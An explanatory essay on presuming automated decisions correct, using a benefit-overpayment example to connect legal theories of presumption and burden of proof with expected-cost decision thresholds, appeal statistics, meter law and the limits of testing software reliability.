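# Should automated decisions be presumed correct? Default trust, default distrust and the burden of proof

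## What does it mean to presume that a machine is right?

An automated decision is a machine output that people or other machines act on, such as a shortfall reported by an accounting program, a declined card payment, or a step that an AI agent takes on somebody's computer. People check only some of these outputs, so an organisation needs a default for the rest. Under a policy of default trust, the output stands, or the machine may act, unless someone shows a reason against it. Under a policy of default distrust, the output has no effect, or the machine may not act, until someone shows that it is good enough. Lawyers and philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for choosing between these policies to discuss missing persons and criminal defendants, but it applies fairly well to machines.

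Suppose a woman named Ruth works variable hours in a care home and receives a monthly housing benefit that falls as her earnings rise. The benefit agency's software compares the earnings she declared for March with the wages her employer reported to the tax office. The figures do not match, so the software flags her as overpaid. Ruth may have left out a shift, or the employer's report may have covered five weeks and her declaration four. Nobody at the agency has opened the file, and Ruth does not know about the flag.

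If nobody acts, either the payment system starts taking money out of Ruth's June benefit, or the flag sits in a queue and she receives the full amount. If Ruth and the agency then disagree, either Ruth has to prove that she declared her wages correctly, or the agency has to prove that she did not. A mistake may leave Ruth short on rent for months while she disputes a wrong flag, or the agency may lose real overpayments because it could not collect them in time.

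An agency can set these three things separately, so "trust the computer" is an incomplete instruction. The agency could require Ruth to prove the flag wrong but wait to collect until she has answered. It could also collect at once and pay her interest if the flag turns out to be wrong.

### Presumptions, burdens and standards

A presumption is a rule that people should proceed as if something were true until enough evidence shows otherwise. It is easily mistaken for an estimate of probability, a reading that Archbishop Whately warned against. His *Elements of Rhetoric* (1846) is the usual starting point for modern discussions of presumption. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) quotes his description of a presumption as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that a claim stands until somebody brings a sufficient reason against it.

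In Ruth's case, a presumption in favor of the flag conflicts with one in favor of the agency's earlier decision to award her the benefit, which she could argue stands until the agency shows a mistake in it. Whately accepted that one presumption can rebut another and shift the burden of proof back to the other side. But he left it to common sense to decide which presumption prevails, which Godden and Walton reasonably find inadequate. A benefit agency needs a written rule for deciding this.

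Most presumptions are rebuttable, meaning that contrary evidence can defeat them. A few are irrebuttable. *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) uses the Latin legal terms *iuris tantum* for the first kind and *iuris et de iure* for the second. Where the law conclusively presumes that a child under a certain age cannot form criminal intent, for example, no evidence about the particular child can defeat the presumption. An irrebuttable presumption in favour of the flag would make Ruth's payslips irrelevant. Few people would defend that openly, but a rebuttable presumption can become very hard to defeat in practice. David Allen Green, who writes on English law, argues that the danger lies in what is presumed and what it takes to rebut it, and that a presumption begins to cause miscarriages of justice if rebuttal is unrealistic.

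A party with the burden of proof on a point must produce evidence for it, or persuade the decision-maker of it, or else lose on that point. Bodlović (2022), in *Presumptions in argumentation*, uses an example to distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Anne and Jim are about to leave the house, and the forecast gives a 50% chance of rain. Getting soaked would be worse than carrying an umbrella they don't need, so they presume that it will rain. Jim would rather leave the umbrella at home, so he has the burden of production. He can meet it with a modest argument, such as another forecast that gives 45%. That is enough to open the discussion but not to win it, because Jim also has the burden of persuasion, which requires his evidence to reach a set level, called the standard of proof. Suppose the standard is that rain must be less than 40% likely. If Jim gets the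 figure down to 41%, they still take the umbrella, because any remaining uncertainty counts in Anne's favour. If he makes a stronger argument, such as a forecast of 25%, Anne has to produce evidence of her own.

Ruth's payslip works like the 45% forecast. It should be enough to make an official open the file, but whether it is enough to win depends on the standard of proof. Engel (2021) notes in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?* that the law tends to set different standards for private disputes and criminal trials. In common-law countries, a civil claim usually has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same flag might then be enough to justify recovering the money but far from enough to convict Ruth of fraud.

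People also have an incentive to presume things, which is easy to miss in conversation. Godden and Walton point out that a party who may presume a premise gets all the benefits of asserting it without having to defend it. A shrewd arguer would therefore presume as much as possible, and a shrewd opponent would always refuse. Jim can refuse, but Ruth can't, because the agency controls her payments. The logician Alfred Sidgwick noted this difference in 1884. He wrote that outside an institution with the authority to frame rules, placing the burden of proof on someone amounts to asking a favour, and the worst that follows from a refusal is an unconvinced audience. A benefit agency has that authority and can also deduct money.

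### Ullmann-Margalit's account

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the idea its standard modern form in "On Presumption" (1983), which brought the legal notion into the theory of practical reasoning. She writes it as Pres(P, Q), where P is the fact that raises the presumption and Q is the fact presumed. Under the rule behind this formula, which Engel sets out, anyone who has to decide and is given P should proceed as if Q were true, unless and until they have sufficient reason to think that Q is false. In Ruth's case, P is "the software has flagged an overpayment" and Q is "the agency overpaid her". The rule supports only the conclusion "presumably Q", so the agency may act as if it overpaid Ruth, but it could still be wrong.

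Such a rule is useful only when information is missing or conflicting, so that nobody can reach a reasoned judgment, and somebody still has to act. A journalist looking into Ruth's case can suspend judgment for as long as she likes, but the agency has to pay or not pay on the first of the month. Pettigrew, in a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, describes a presumption as a second-order decision, meaning a decision about how to make other decisions. One reason to settle the matter once is to keep individual judges from breaking ties haphazardly or out of prejudice, and the same reason applies to caseworkers.

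Having to decide is not a reason to decide one way rather than another, so each presumption needs its own justification. Ullmann-Margalit identified three kinds of justification, and Matida (2016) goes through them with their legal examples in *El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción*.

One reason to presume something is that it is likely to be true. Courts presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead (the period varies by country), partly because most such people are. Demanding direct proof would waste time and produce more mistakes.

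Another reason for a presumption is that one kind of error can be worse than the other. The presumption of innocence expresses a preference for acquitting the guilty over convicting the innocent, and it would still hold even if statistics showed that most defendants are guilty. Ullmann-Margalit thought this kind of reason the most important. In her view, likelihood on its own is neither necessary nor sufficient for a presumption. She thought it gives a decision-maker good advice for the case at hand, but that a binding rule needs something more.

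The remaining kind of presumption is procedural. When a passenger is harmed on a railway, a court may presume that the company was negligent, even if nobody believes that companies usually are negligent or that wrongly blaming one is less serious than wrongly clearing it. The presumption gives the inquiry a useful starting point, plausibly because only the company knows how it ran the train.

Engel thinks she played down evidence too much. Many legal presumptions follow the ordinary balance of probability, and anyone who rebuts one does so with evidence. She would be on safer ground claiming only that probability cannot fully account for presumptions. Matida doubts that every presumption needs a basic fact P to trigger it. That objection matters less for machine outputs, since the output itself can serve as P.

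The three justifications can support different conclusions in Ruth's case. Likelihood depends on how often such flags are right, which can be counted. People will disagree about whether it is worse to leave a household short of rent or to pay out public money wrongly. The procedural consideration suggests splitting the work of producing evidence, because Ruth has the payslips while the agency has the wage data and the matching rules. An agency that defends its presumption by saying "the software is usually right" addresses only likelihood.

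The justification for a presumption also affects what it takes to defeat it. Ruth might rebut the flag by showing that the agency paid her the right amount. Or she might undercut it by showing that the employer's wage file for March was corrupt, which wouldn't establish what she earned but would remove the reason to think the flag was accurate. Bodlović applies the second kind of attack to the umbrella example. If the forecasting website turns out to be playing an April Fool's joke, its 50% forecast is worthless. But if the ordinary chance of rain at that time of year is also 50%, Anne should still take the umbrella, because she is as uncertain as before and getting soaked is still the worse outcome. By the same reasoning, a corrupt wage file ought to defeat a presumption that rests on the software's good record. A presumption that rests on protecting public funds might still hold, and Ruth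 would then have to prove her earnings as well.

### One output, or the whole system

The presumption discussed so far applies to a single flag. A separate question is whether the agency may let the software collect money as an autonomous system, meaning one whose outputs take effect without a person approving each one. The answer depends largely on the software's reliability (how often it performs as required over many uses), how much harm its mistakes do, and how easily people can undo them.

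Whether a program may act alone is a separate question from whether its output should be presumed correct. A bank may let card fraud software block payments within seconds, without human review, even though it knows many of the blocks will be mistaken, because a late block is useless and a customer can lift a block with a phone call. The bank need not treat any particular block as showing that fraud took place, and if it wants to accuse the customer of something, it can give the block no weight. Conversely, a doctor may accept a laboratory's blood-sugar reading without repeating the test, while the hospital forbids the analyser to start treatment.

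When an agency lets its software deduct money from Ruth's benefit and also makes her disprove the flag, it grants two permissions that need separate justification. A year of good test results can help justify letting the software run. But those results don't establish that the March flag is right, especially if March was a five-week month and the tests didn't include one. Legal rules can link a computer's general reliability to the accuracy of a single record. English courts, for example, presume that a computer was working and accept a record from it on that basis.

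### Presuming without believing

Neither permission requires anyone to trust the software in the sense of feeling confident in it. Ullmann-Margalit's rule lets a person treat Q as true in order to reach a decision, but "it neither requires nor entitles one to believe that q" (quoted in Matida). The American jurist James Bradley Thayer had made the related point in 1889 that the law can fix the legal effect of a fact but cannot order a judge to draw an inference, because it has no rules governing anyone's reasoning.

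In *Presunciones*, Mendonca explains the gap with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept a proposition is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, even if they think it is false, but they cannot choose what to believe in this way. So a judge is not being inconsistent if she acquits a defendant she thinks is guilty.

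Engel doesn't think this is the whole story. He observes that it is odd to say "I presume that P, but I do not believe ...". When the journalist Henry Morton Stanley greeted an elderly stranger at Ujiji in 1871 with "Dr Livingstone, I presume?", he had evidence, held a tentative view, and was testing it. Engel seems right about presuming as something a person does while trying to find something out, but this is a weaker objection when the presumption is a rule that an institution imposes on its staff. Such a rule applies whatever the staff believe. An official who has seen a dozen bad flags this month may still have to collect from Ruth, and a colleague who trusts the software completely may work under rules that give its flags no weight.

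### When the speaker is an instrument

Philosophers who study testimony disagree about whether a person may, by default, believe what someone says without first checking the speaker. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), and Tyler Burge, in "Content Preservation" (1993), hold that people may accept what others tell them unless there is reason for doubt. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes Coady as treating testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory. Elizabeth Fricker replied in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that a hearer needs positive grounds for thinking the speaker sincere and competent.

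The case for a default right to believe does not transfer easily to Ruth's flag. Coady argues that people could not even understand a language whose speakers mostly said false things. Burge argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to say what is true. But a programmer wrote the words "overpayment detected" in advance, so they would be just as intelligible if every flag were false.

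Fricker's demand also changes, because an instrument has no sincerity to assess. The question narrows to whether it works and whether it received the right data, although the people who build it, run it and supply its data can still mislead. Godden and Walton report that Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher who wrote at length on presumption, extended the presumption in favour of eyesight and memory to telescopes and calculating machines. The comparison is fair for a telescope, because its user can walk up to the distant object and look, but Ruth has no similar way to check the agency's data matching.

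Software has one advantage over human speakers, which is that its general reliability can feasibly be checked. Defenders of default belief often say that nobody has checked enough testimony to establish that it is generally reliable, an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists as the problem of an insufficient inductive base. But an agency can run thousands of old cases through a program, compare the flags with known answers, and have the positive grounds that Fricker asks for. Ruth cannot do this, and her single letter gives her no sign of a pattern. A program that mishandles five-week months will do so for every claimant whose employer reports that way, whereas a clerk who misreads one payslip may read the next one properly.

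## When does accepting a machine's output by default do less harm?

Whether a benefit agency should act on flags that nobody has reviewed or ignore them depends on how often each policy would lead to a mistake and how much harm those mistakes would do.

Let p be the probability that a flag is correct, A the harm of acting on a wrong flag, and R the loss from setting aside a correct one. Accepting a flag costs (1 − p)A on average, because the harm arises only when the flag is wrong. Setting it aside costs pR. Accepting therefore does less harm when

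(1 − p)A < pR, or equivalently when p > A/(A + R).

If acting on a wrong flag is as bad as ignoring a correct one, acting does less expected harm when the flag is more than 50% likely to be correct. If acting on a wrong flag is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and if it is nine times as bad, to 90%. Knowing that the software is usually right is therefore enough only when acting on a wrong flag is no worse than ignoring a correct one.

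*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to donated kidneys, which a hospital system can either keep in the normal sequence of offers or route outside it. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence is twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, the kidney should stay only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds. Somebody still has to decide how bad each mistake is, and the other ratios tested in the study put the threshold anywhere from 10% to 91%.

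### Adding a check

The agency can also pay an official to check the flag. Suppose for now that a check costs c and always finds the truth. Checking is better than accepting the flag when c is less than (1 − p)A, and better than setting it aside when c is less than pR. Checking is therefore the best option when p lies between c/R and 1 − c/A. Below that range the agency should set the flag aside, and above it the agency should accept the flag. The range narrows as checks get more expensive, and it disappears once c exceeds AR/(A + R).

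Medicine has used this three-way rule for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for deciding whether to withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) does the same for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar if it was high. The thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should then need a higher probability before it acts.

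### Flags on 100,000 claims

Suppose the benefit agency runs 100,000 claims through its software and 1% of them are fraudulent. The software correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only 950 of the 5,900 flags, or 16%, are correct.

The gap between 95% and 16% comes from the base rate, which is how common fraud is among the claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false flags than there are frauds.

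If acting on a wrong flag does £2,000 of harm and ignoring a correct one loses £1,000, accepting flags by default does less harm only when more than two-thirds of them are correct. The 16% here is far below that threshold. The table gives the total cost of each policy.

| Policy for the 5,900 flags | Mistakes that remain | Cost if a check costs £100 | Cost if a check costs £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
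| Accept them all | 4,950 wrongful collections | £9.9 million | £9.9 million |
| Set them all aside | 950 frauds ignored | £950,000 | £950,000 |
| Check them all | None | £590,000 | £1.18 million |

At £100 a check, the agency should check every flag. At £200 it should ignore them all, because following up a flag that is right 16% of the time is worth only about £161. Accepting every flag is by far the worst policy at either price, since it costs about £1,680 a flag. An official who mistook the 95% figure for p would not notice, because accepting would seem to cost 5% of £2,000, or £100 a flag, the same as the cheaper check.

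The software passes 94,100 claims, of which only 50 are fraudulent, so a pass is right 99.95% of the time. Checking all of them at £100 each would cost £9.4 million and save £50,000. The agency should therefore trust the program by default when it clears a claim, even though it should distrust the same program by default when it flags one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) explains more generally that no single confidence threshold can serve for both kinds of output, because false alarms and misses do different amounts of harm.

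### When the checker makes mistakes

That paper also allows for reviewers' mistakes, which change the result in the benefit example. Suppose officials misjudge one flag in ten, whether the flag is right or wrong. Their mistakes would raise the cost of a £100 check by about £184, to £284, so ignoring the flag, at £161, would be better. Officials would have to be right nearly 97% of the time for the £100 check to be worth making.

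Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured when it helps to hand a case to a person. They asked about 1,500 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the model, mainly because they overrated their own information. Between those values, they did better than the model. At 50%, where following the model is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

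In a second experiment, the model decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest. This combination was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the model's advice. An August 2026 version of the paper estimates the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that is right 86.4% of the time alone. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Having people decide every case with the model's advice would lower accuracy to 83%. The calculation treats people's time as free, so even a modest charge for it could cancel the gain.

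A check is also less useful when the reviewer looks at the same evidence as the machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat overlapping information as if it were independent. When the overlap is severe, relying on the AI alone is best once it is more accurate than the person. When the overlap is moderate, the AI needs a larger lead in accuracy, because the person still adds something. An official who rereads the wage file that produced Ruth's flag is likely to repeat the mistake, so checking her payslips would be much more useful.

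### Waiting for people to object

The agency can rely on appeals instead of checks only if most of the people it has wrongly flagged challenge the decision and win. If one in ten of the 4,950 succeeds, 4,455 errors stand and do £8.9 million of harm. Checking all 5,900 flags would cost £590,000, about a fifteenth as much, and even at £200 a check it would cost £1.18 million.

If a share s of the wrongly flagged get their money back in full, the average harm of a wrong flag falls from A to (1 − s)A. If one in ten wins a challenge, the threshold for accepting a flag drops only from 67% to 64%. If nine in ten win, it drops to 17%, and accepting every flag becomes almost as good as ignoring them all. About 94% would have to win to match the £100 check, assuming that a challenge costs them nothing and that nobody who committed fraud wins one. An agency can therefore make the same default far more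 or less harmful by changing how hard it is to rebut. For much the same reason, Horvitz recommends making unwanted actions easy to stop.

People may rarely challenge decisions even when most challenges succeed. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people. They often require approval before treatment, and in 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and that insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed, or about 9% of all refusals. In more recent figures from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 67% of appeals succeeded, and again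 few people appealed.

These figures cover refusals by staff as well as by software, and KFF notes that some refusals may have been reversed only because the first request lacked the right documents. The figures also don't show how many of the 3.6 million unchallenged refusals in 2024 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80% of the rest were wrong too. An insurer would be equally unjustified in assuming that people who didn't appeal agreed with the refusal.

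### Why meters are different

Accepting readings by default works well for gas and electricity meters. Under Britain's *Electricity Act 1989*, courts presume that a meter of an approved type, installed in an approved way, registered within set margins of error "unless the contrary is proved". If it did, the quantity it registered is conclusively presumed correct, so nobody can litigate over errors within those margins. Meters are tested before their readings are trusted. According to the British government's guidance, *National regulation*, a supplier may not bill from a gas meter until an official examiner, or someone acting on the examiner's authority, has stamped it.

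Suppose that 1% of meter readings are wrong, that accepting a wrong reading or rejecting a correct one costs £300, and that testing a meter costs £50. Accepting a reading then costs £3 on average, compared with £50 for testing the meter and £297 for rejecting the reading, so testing every meter before every bill would waste money.

The sums change once a customer complains. In 2012, customers or suppliers disputed 1,865 domestic gas meters, of which 77% proved accurate, according to the National Measurement Office's *Gas Meters* (2012). At a 23% chance of a fault, accepting the reading costs £69 on average, more than the £50 test. Some of the faulty meters ran slow, which favours the customer. The office's *Gas Meter Dispute Report 2013* (2013) warns that disputed meters are not representative of meters in general. A supplier can therefore sensibly test disputed meters and trust the rest.

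Even a well-tested instrument can have a fault its test misses. The Court of Appeal's *B & D Clays & Chemicals Ltd and Castle Water Ltd* (2026) describes a dispute over a £28,014 water bill. The meter had passed its accuracy test, but the average use it recorded had jumped from 3.5 to 14.2 cubic metres a day. An expert instructed by both sides had once seen two digits roll over together on a meter of that type. The parties disagreed about whether a customer could rely on such evidence at all once the meter had passed. A rule that excluded it would make the presumption impossible to rebut for any fault the standard test cannot detect.

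### Problems with the rule

In practice, the agency may not know p. It may be guessing at the base rate, and an average can hide a group for whom nearly every flag is wrong, such as people with five-week pay months. Estimating p properly takes separate evidence, but a rough range is often enough to choose a policy. If each check costs £100, checking is better than either default for any p between 10% and 95%. An agency that knows only that some of its flags are right and some are wrong should therefore check them until it learns more.

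There is also some reason to err on the side of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who decides how many minutes to spend looking for a mistake in an AI's draft. In its example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, dealing with one that slips through takes ten hours, and checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, counting later repairs, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked nine figures in each brief. When he told it that mistakes were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The model would not suit card fraud, where a slow check can be useless.

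A more serious problem is that A and R fall on different people. The agency loses the £1,000 when it ignores a fraud, while Ruth bears most of the £2,000 when it wrongly collects from her. If the agency bears only £100 of her loss, as staff time spent on complaints, accepting a flag costs it about £84. Checking or ignoring the flag would cost it more, so an agency that considers only its own budget will choose the policy that does the most harm overall. Making the agency compensate people for wrongful collections would at least partly correct this, because their losses would then count against its budget.

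Individual workers can have skewed incentives too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who is penalized for visibly relying on AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty matters as much to her as ten percentage points of accuracy, she will keep her own answer when she is 75% sure of it, even though switching to the AI's would make her more accurate.

The rule also considers one flag at a time, whereas a single fault can produce thousands of wrong flags. The expected harm may be the same as from thousands of unrelated mistakes, but a shared fault can overwhelm an appeals office all at once. A shared fault also makes checking more valuable. Suppose five-week months cause 3,000 of the 4,950 false flags. An official who checks 20 flags at random, for £4,000 at the higher price, will find about ten with the same problem. If the agency then corrects the matching rule without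 losing any true flags, 2,900 flags remain and a third of them are right. Checking each one at £200 is now worthwhile, although it wasn't before. So an agency should check a sample even when the single-flag calculation favours ignoring every flag.

People may also change their behaviour in response to the policy. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the best standard of evidence depends on how much wrongdoing it deters and how much innocent activity it discourages, which have little to do with the usual probability standards. If claimants learned that the agency ignores every flag, more of them might cheat. If fraud doubled to 2%, 28% of flags would be right and a £200 check would again be worth its cost. Collecting on every flag would also deter fraud, but it could put honest people off claiming.

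Some people would reject the £2,000 figure altogether, because they think a false accusation of fraud wrongs the accused in a way that catching more fraudsters cannot make up for. But if A were infinite, the agency could never accuse anyone, because its officials make mistakes too. Any standard short of certainty implies some ratio between the two errors. Requiring 90% certainty, for example, treats acting wrongly as nine times as bad as failing to act. The philosopher Larry Laudan has criticised even the criminal standard for acquitting large numbers of guilty people, but *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* contests this charge.

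The objection is more persuasive as a case for limiting what the agency may trade away. The agency could cap the share of wrong decisions and choose the cheapest policy within that cap. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes this approach with AI-generated answers, automating as many as possible while controlling the error rate among those released and sending the rest to experts. For AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests that future work explore mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. A 5% cap would stop the benefit agency from acting on unchecked flags, since 84% of them are wrong. The agency could also require an official to see Ruth's payslips before anyone accuses her of fraud, whatever the check costs.

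## How much evidence would justify presuming that software is correct?

It is reasonable to presume that a stamped gas meter is accurate, partly because its readings tend to drift as its parts wear, and an inspector who tests it at a few flow rates learns a good deal about the rates in between. Software doesn't wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, points out that a program's faults are there from the start. Chance comes in only through the inputs. A program can give correct answers for years until somebody enters the one combination of data that triggers a fault, and it will go wrong every time that combination recurs. If the benefit agency's software mishandles five-week months, it has done so since its first day, but nobody could have noticed until an employer reported such a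 month.

Testers can't infer how a program will behave between tested values, as the meter inspector does with a meter. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, but a program that works for 20 claims and for 40 may still fail for 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, trace software failures to specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part usually fails under too much stress. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. With 5,000 copies in use, each of those faults would cause an error in one of them about once a year.

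A software error can also be invisible. A cracked pipe leaks, whereas a wrong balance looks like any other balance.

### The rule of three

Testing can still limit how often a program is likely to fail. Suppose each trial fails with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large f would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

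(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of runs of n trials would include a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure in the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

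Under this rule, it takes few checks to show that software is modestly reliable. Suppose the benefit agency wants to know whether it can trust the claims its software clears. If a check costs £100 and a missed fraud costs £1,000, checking a cleared claim is worthwhile only if more than 10% of cleared claims are fraudulent. If officials check 30 cleared claims at random and find no fraud, the upper bound on the fraud rate is just under 10%, so £3,000 of checks is enough to justify trusting the rest. Another 270 checks that found no fraud would lower the bound to 1%. The sample must resemble the claims the agency will clear in future.

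The amount of testing needed to support a claim of reliability grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need six years. One fatal crash in that time would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, even though the fleet might well be safer than human drivers.

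Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. If human drivers injured somebody every million miles, 3 million miles without an injury would be enough for that comparison. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because the rare situations that kill people may differ from the common ones that cause minor injuries. A company that updates its software after 200 million miles also has to explain why those miles are still evidence about the new version.

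### One failure in a billion hours

Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, which Littlewood and Strigini describe as probably the most quoted requirement. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement as they quote it excludes software faults, but the software would have to be about as reliable for the aircraft to be that safe in practice. By the rule of three, showing that software is this reliable takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand.

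Engineers have tried to establish reliability faster by repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. After testers had removed one bug from a program, it failed on 98% of inputs, and after six it failed on fewer than 0.08%. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure per billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs take so long to find because frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which makes earlier test results a poor guide to the repaired program's reliability.

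Engineers can also have separate teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A good explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Voting improved reliability in such experiments, but by much less than it would have if failures were independent. To rule out rare joint failures, engineers would have to test for about as long as they would without the extra versions.

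A long run without failures is also weak evidence about a much longer one. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one year without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another year without failure, a 9% chance of ten more, and a 1% chance of a hundred more. American telephone switches were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990.

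An observer who already has good reason to trust a program can expect more of it, but most of that expectation comes from the earlier trust. In one of their examples, a tester wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, and is prepared to test it for a thousand. She has to believe the claim almost fully before she starts. A developer's good record helps less than one might hope. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being sufficiently reliable too. That would be impressive for most purposes, but a 1 in 12 chance of falling short is far too high for an airliner.

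None of this sets one limit for all software. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complain that people credit them with a fixed numerical limit they never proposed. By then, faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt concerned the simulator and the program that checks the results. Some requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

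Software that receives input infrequently is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could in theory demonstrate reliability in the range that airliners need. They add that someone must also work out the right answer to each test, which often takes longer than running it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Benefit software is a promising candidate, because it calculates each claim once a month and can rerun years of old claims overnight. The main expense would be paying officials to establish what each claimant should have received.

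### Why a reliable program may be wrong in a disputed case

Suppose the agency does all this and finds that its software gets only one calculation in a million wrong. At 50 million calculations a year, that is 50 mistakes. If 200 claimants dispute their payments, including all 50 affected by those mistakes, the software is at fault in a quarter of the disputes. An official who tells Ruth that the program is right 99.9999% of the time is quoting its accuracy across all calculations, but the relevant figure is how often the software is at fault in disputes like hers. Likewise, the accuracy of gas meters in general doesn't show how often disputed meters are wrong.

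The record may also overstate how accurate the software is. If a claimant doesn't notice a plausible but wrong deduction, or notices and pays anyway, the agency counts the calculation as a success. Years without apparent problems could therefore include a steady number of unreported errors. Ruth's case may also have led to a dispute because something about it was unusual, and untested faults are most likely to affect unusual cases. Recalculating her March payment by hand from the original wage records would be better evidence of whether it was correct than another million successful payments to other people.

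A general claim that a system is reliable is too vague to settle such a case anyway. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The agency might claim, for example, that its software calculates payments correctly for claimants with one employer and a four-week pay month. Ruth could then see that the claim doesn't cover her.

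Software companies are often unwilling to make even a narrow claim. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby gives an example in an article for the Bar Council, prompted partly by the faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. He quotes the terms of the security company CrowdStrike, whose software crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike supplied the software "as-is", without any warranty, and Thimbleby says that all software comes with similar terms. This is fairly weak evidence that the software is bad, because companies disclaim liability for good products too. But it seems odd to make Ruth disprove something that the manufacturer refuses to promise.

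### Language models and other learned systems

A learned system, such as a language model, is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The rule of three assumes that testers try the same program that people will use, on inputs like those it will receive, and both assumptions are less likely to hold for learned systems. Claimants may start sending photographs instead of typed forms, and fraudsters adapt to whatever the system catches. A provider may also replace the model with a new version, leaving the agency with test results for a model it no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour far more widely than a repair changes an ordinary program's.

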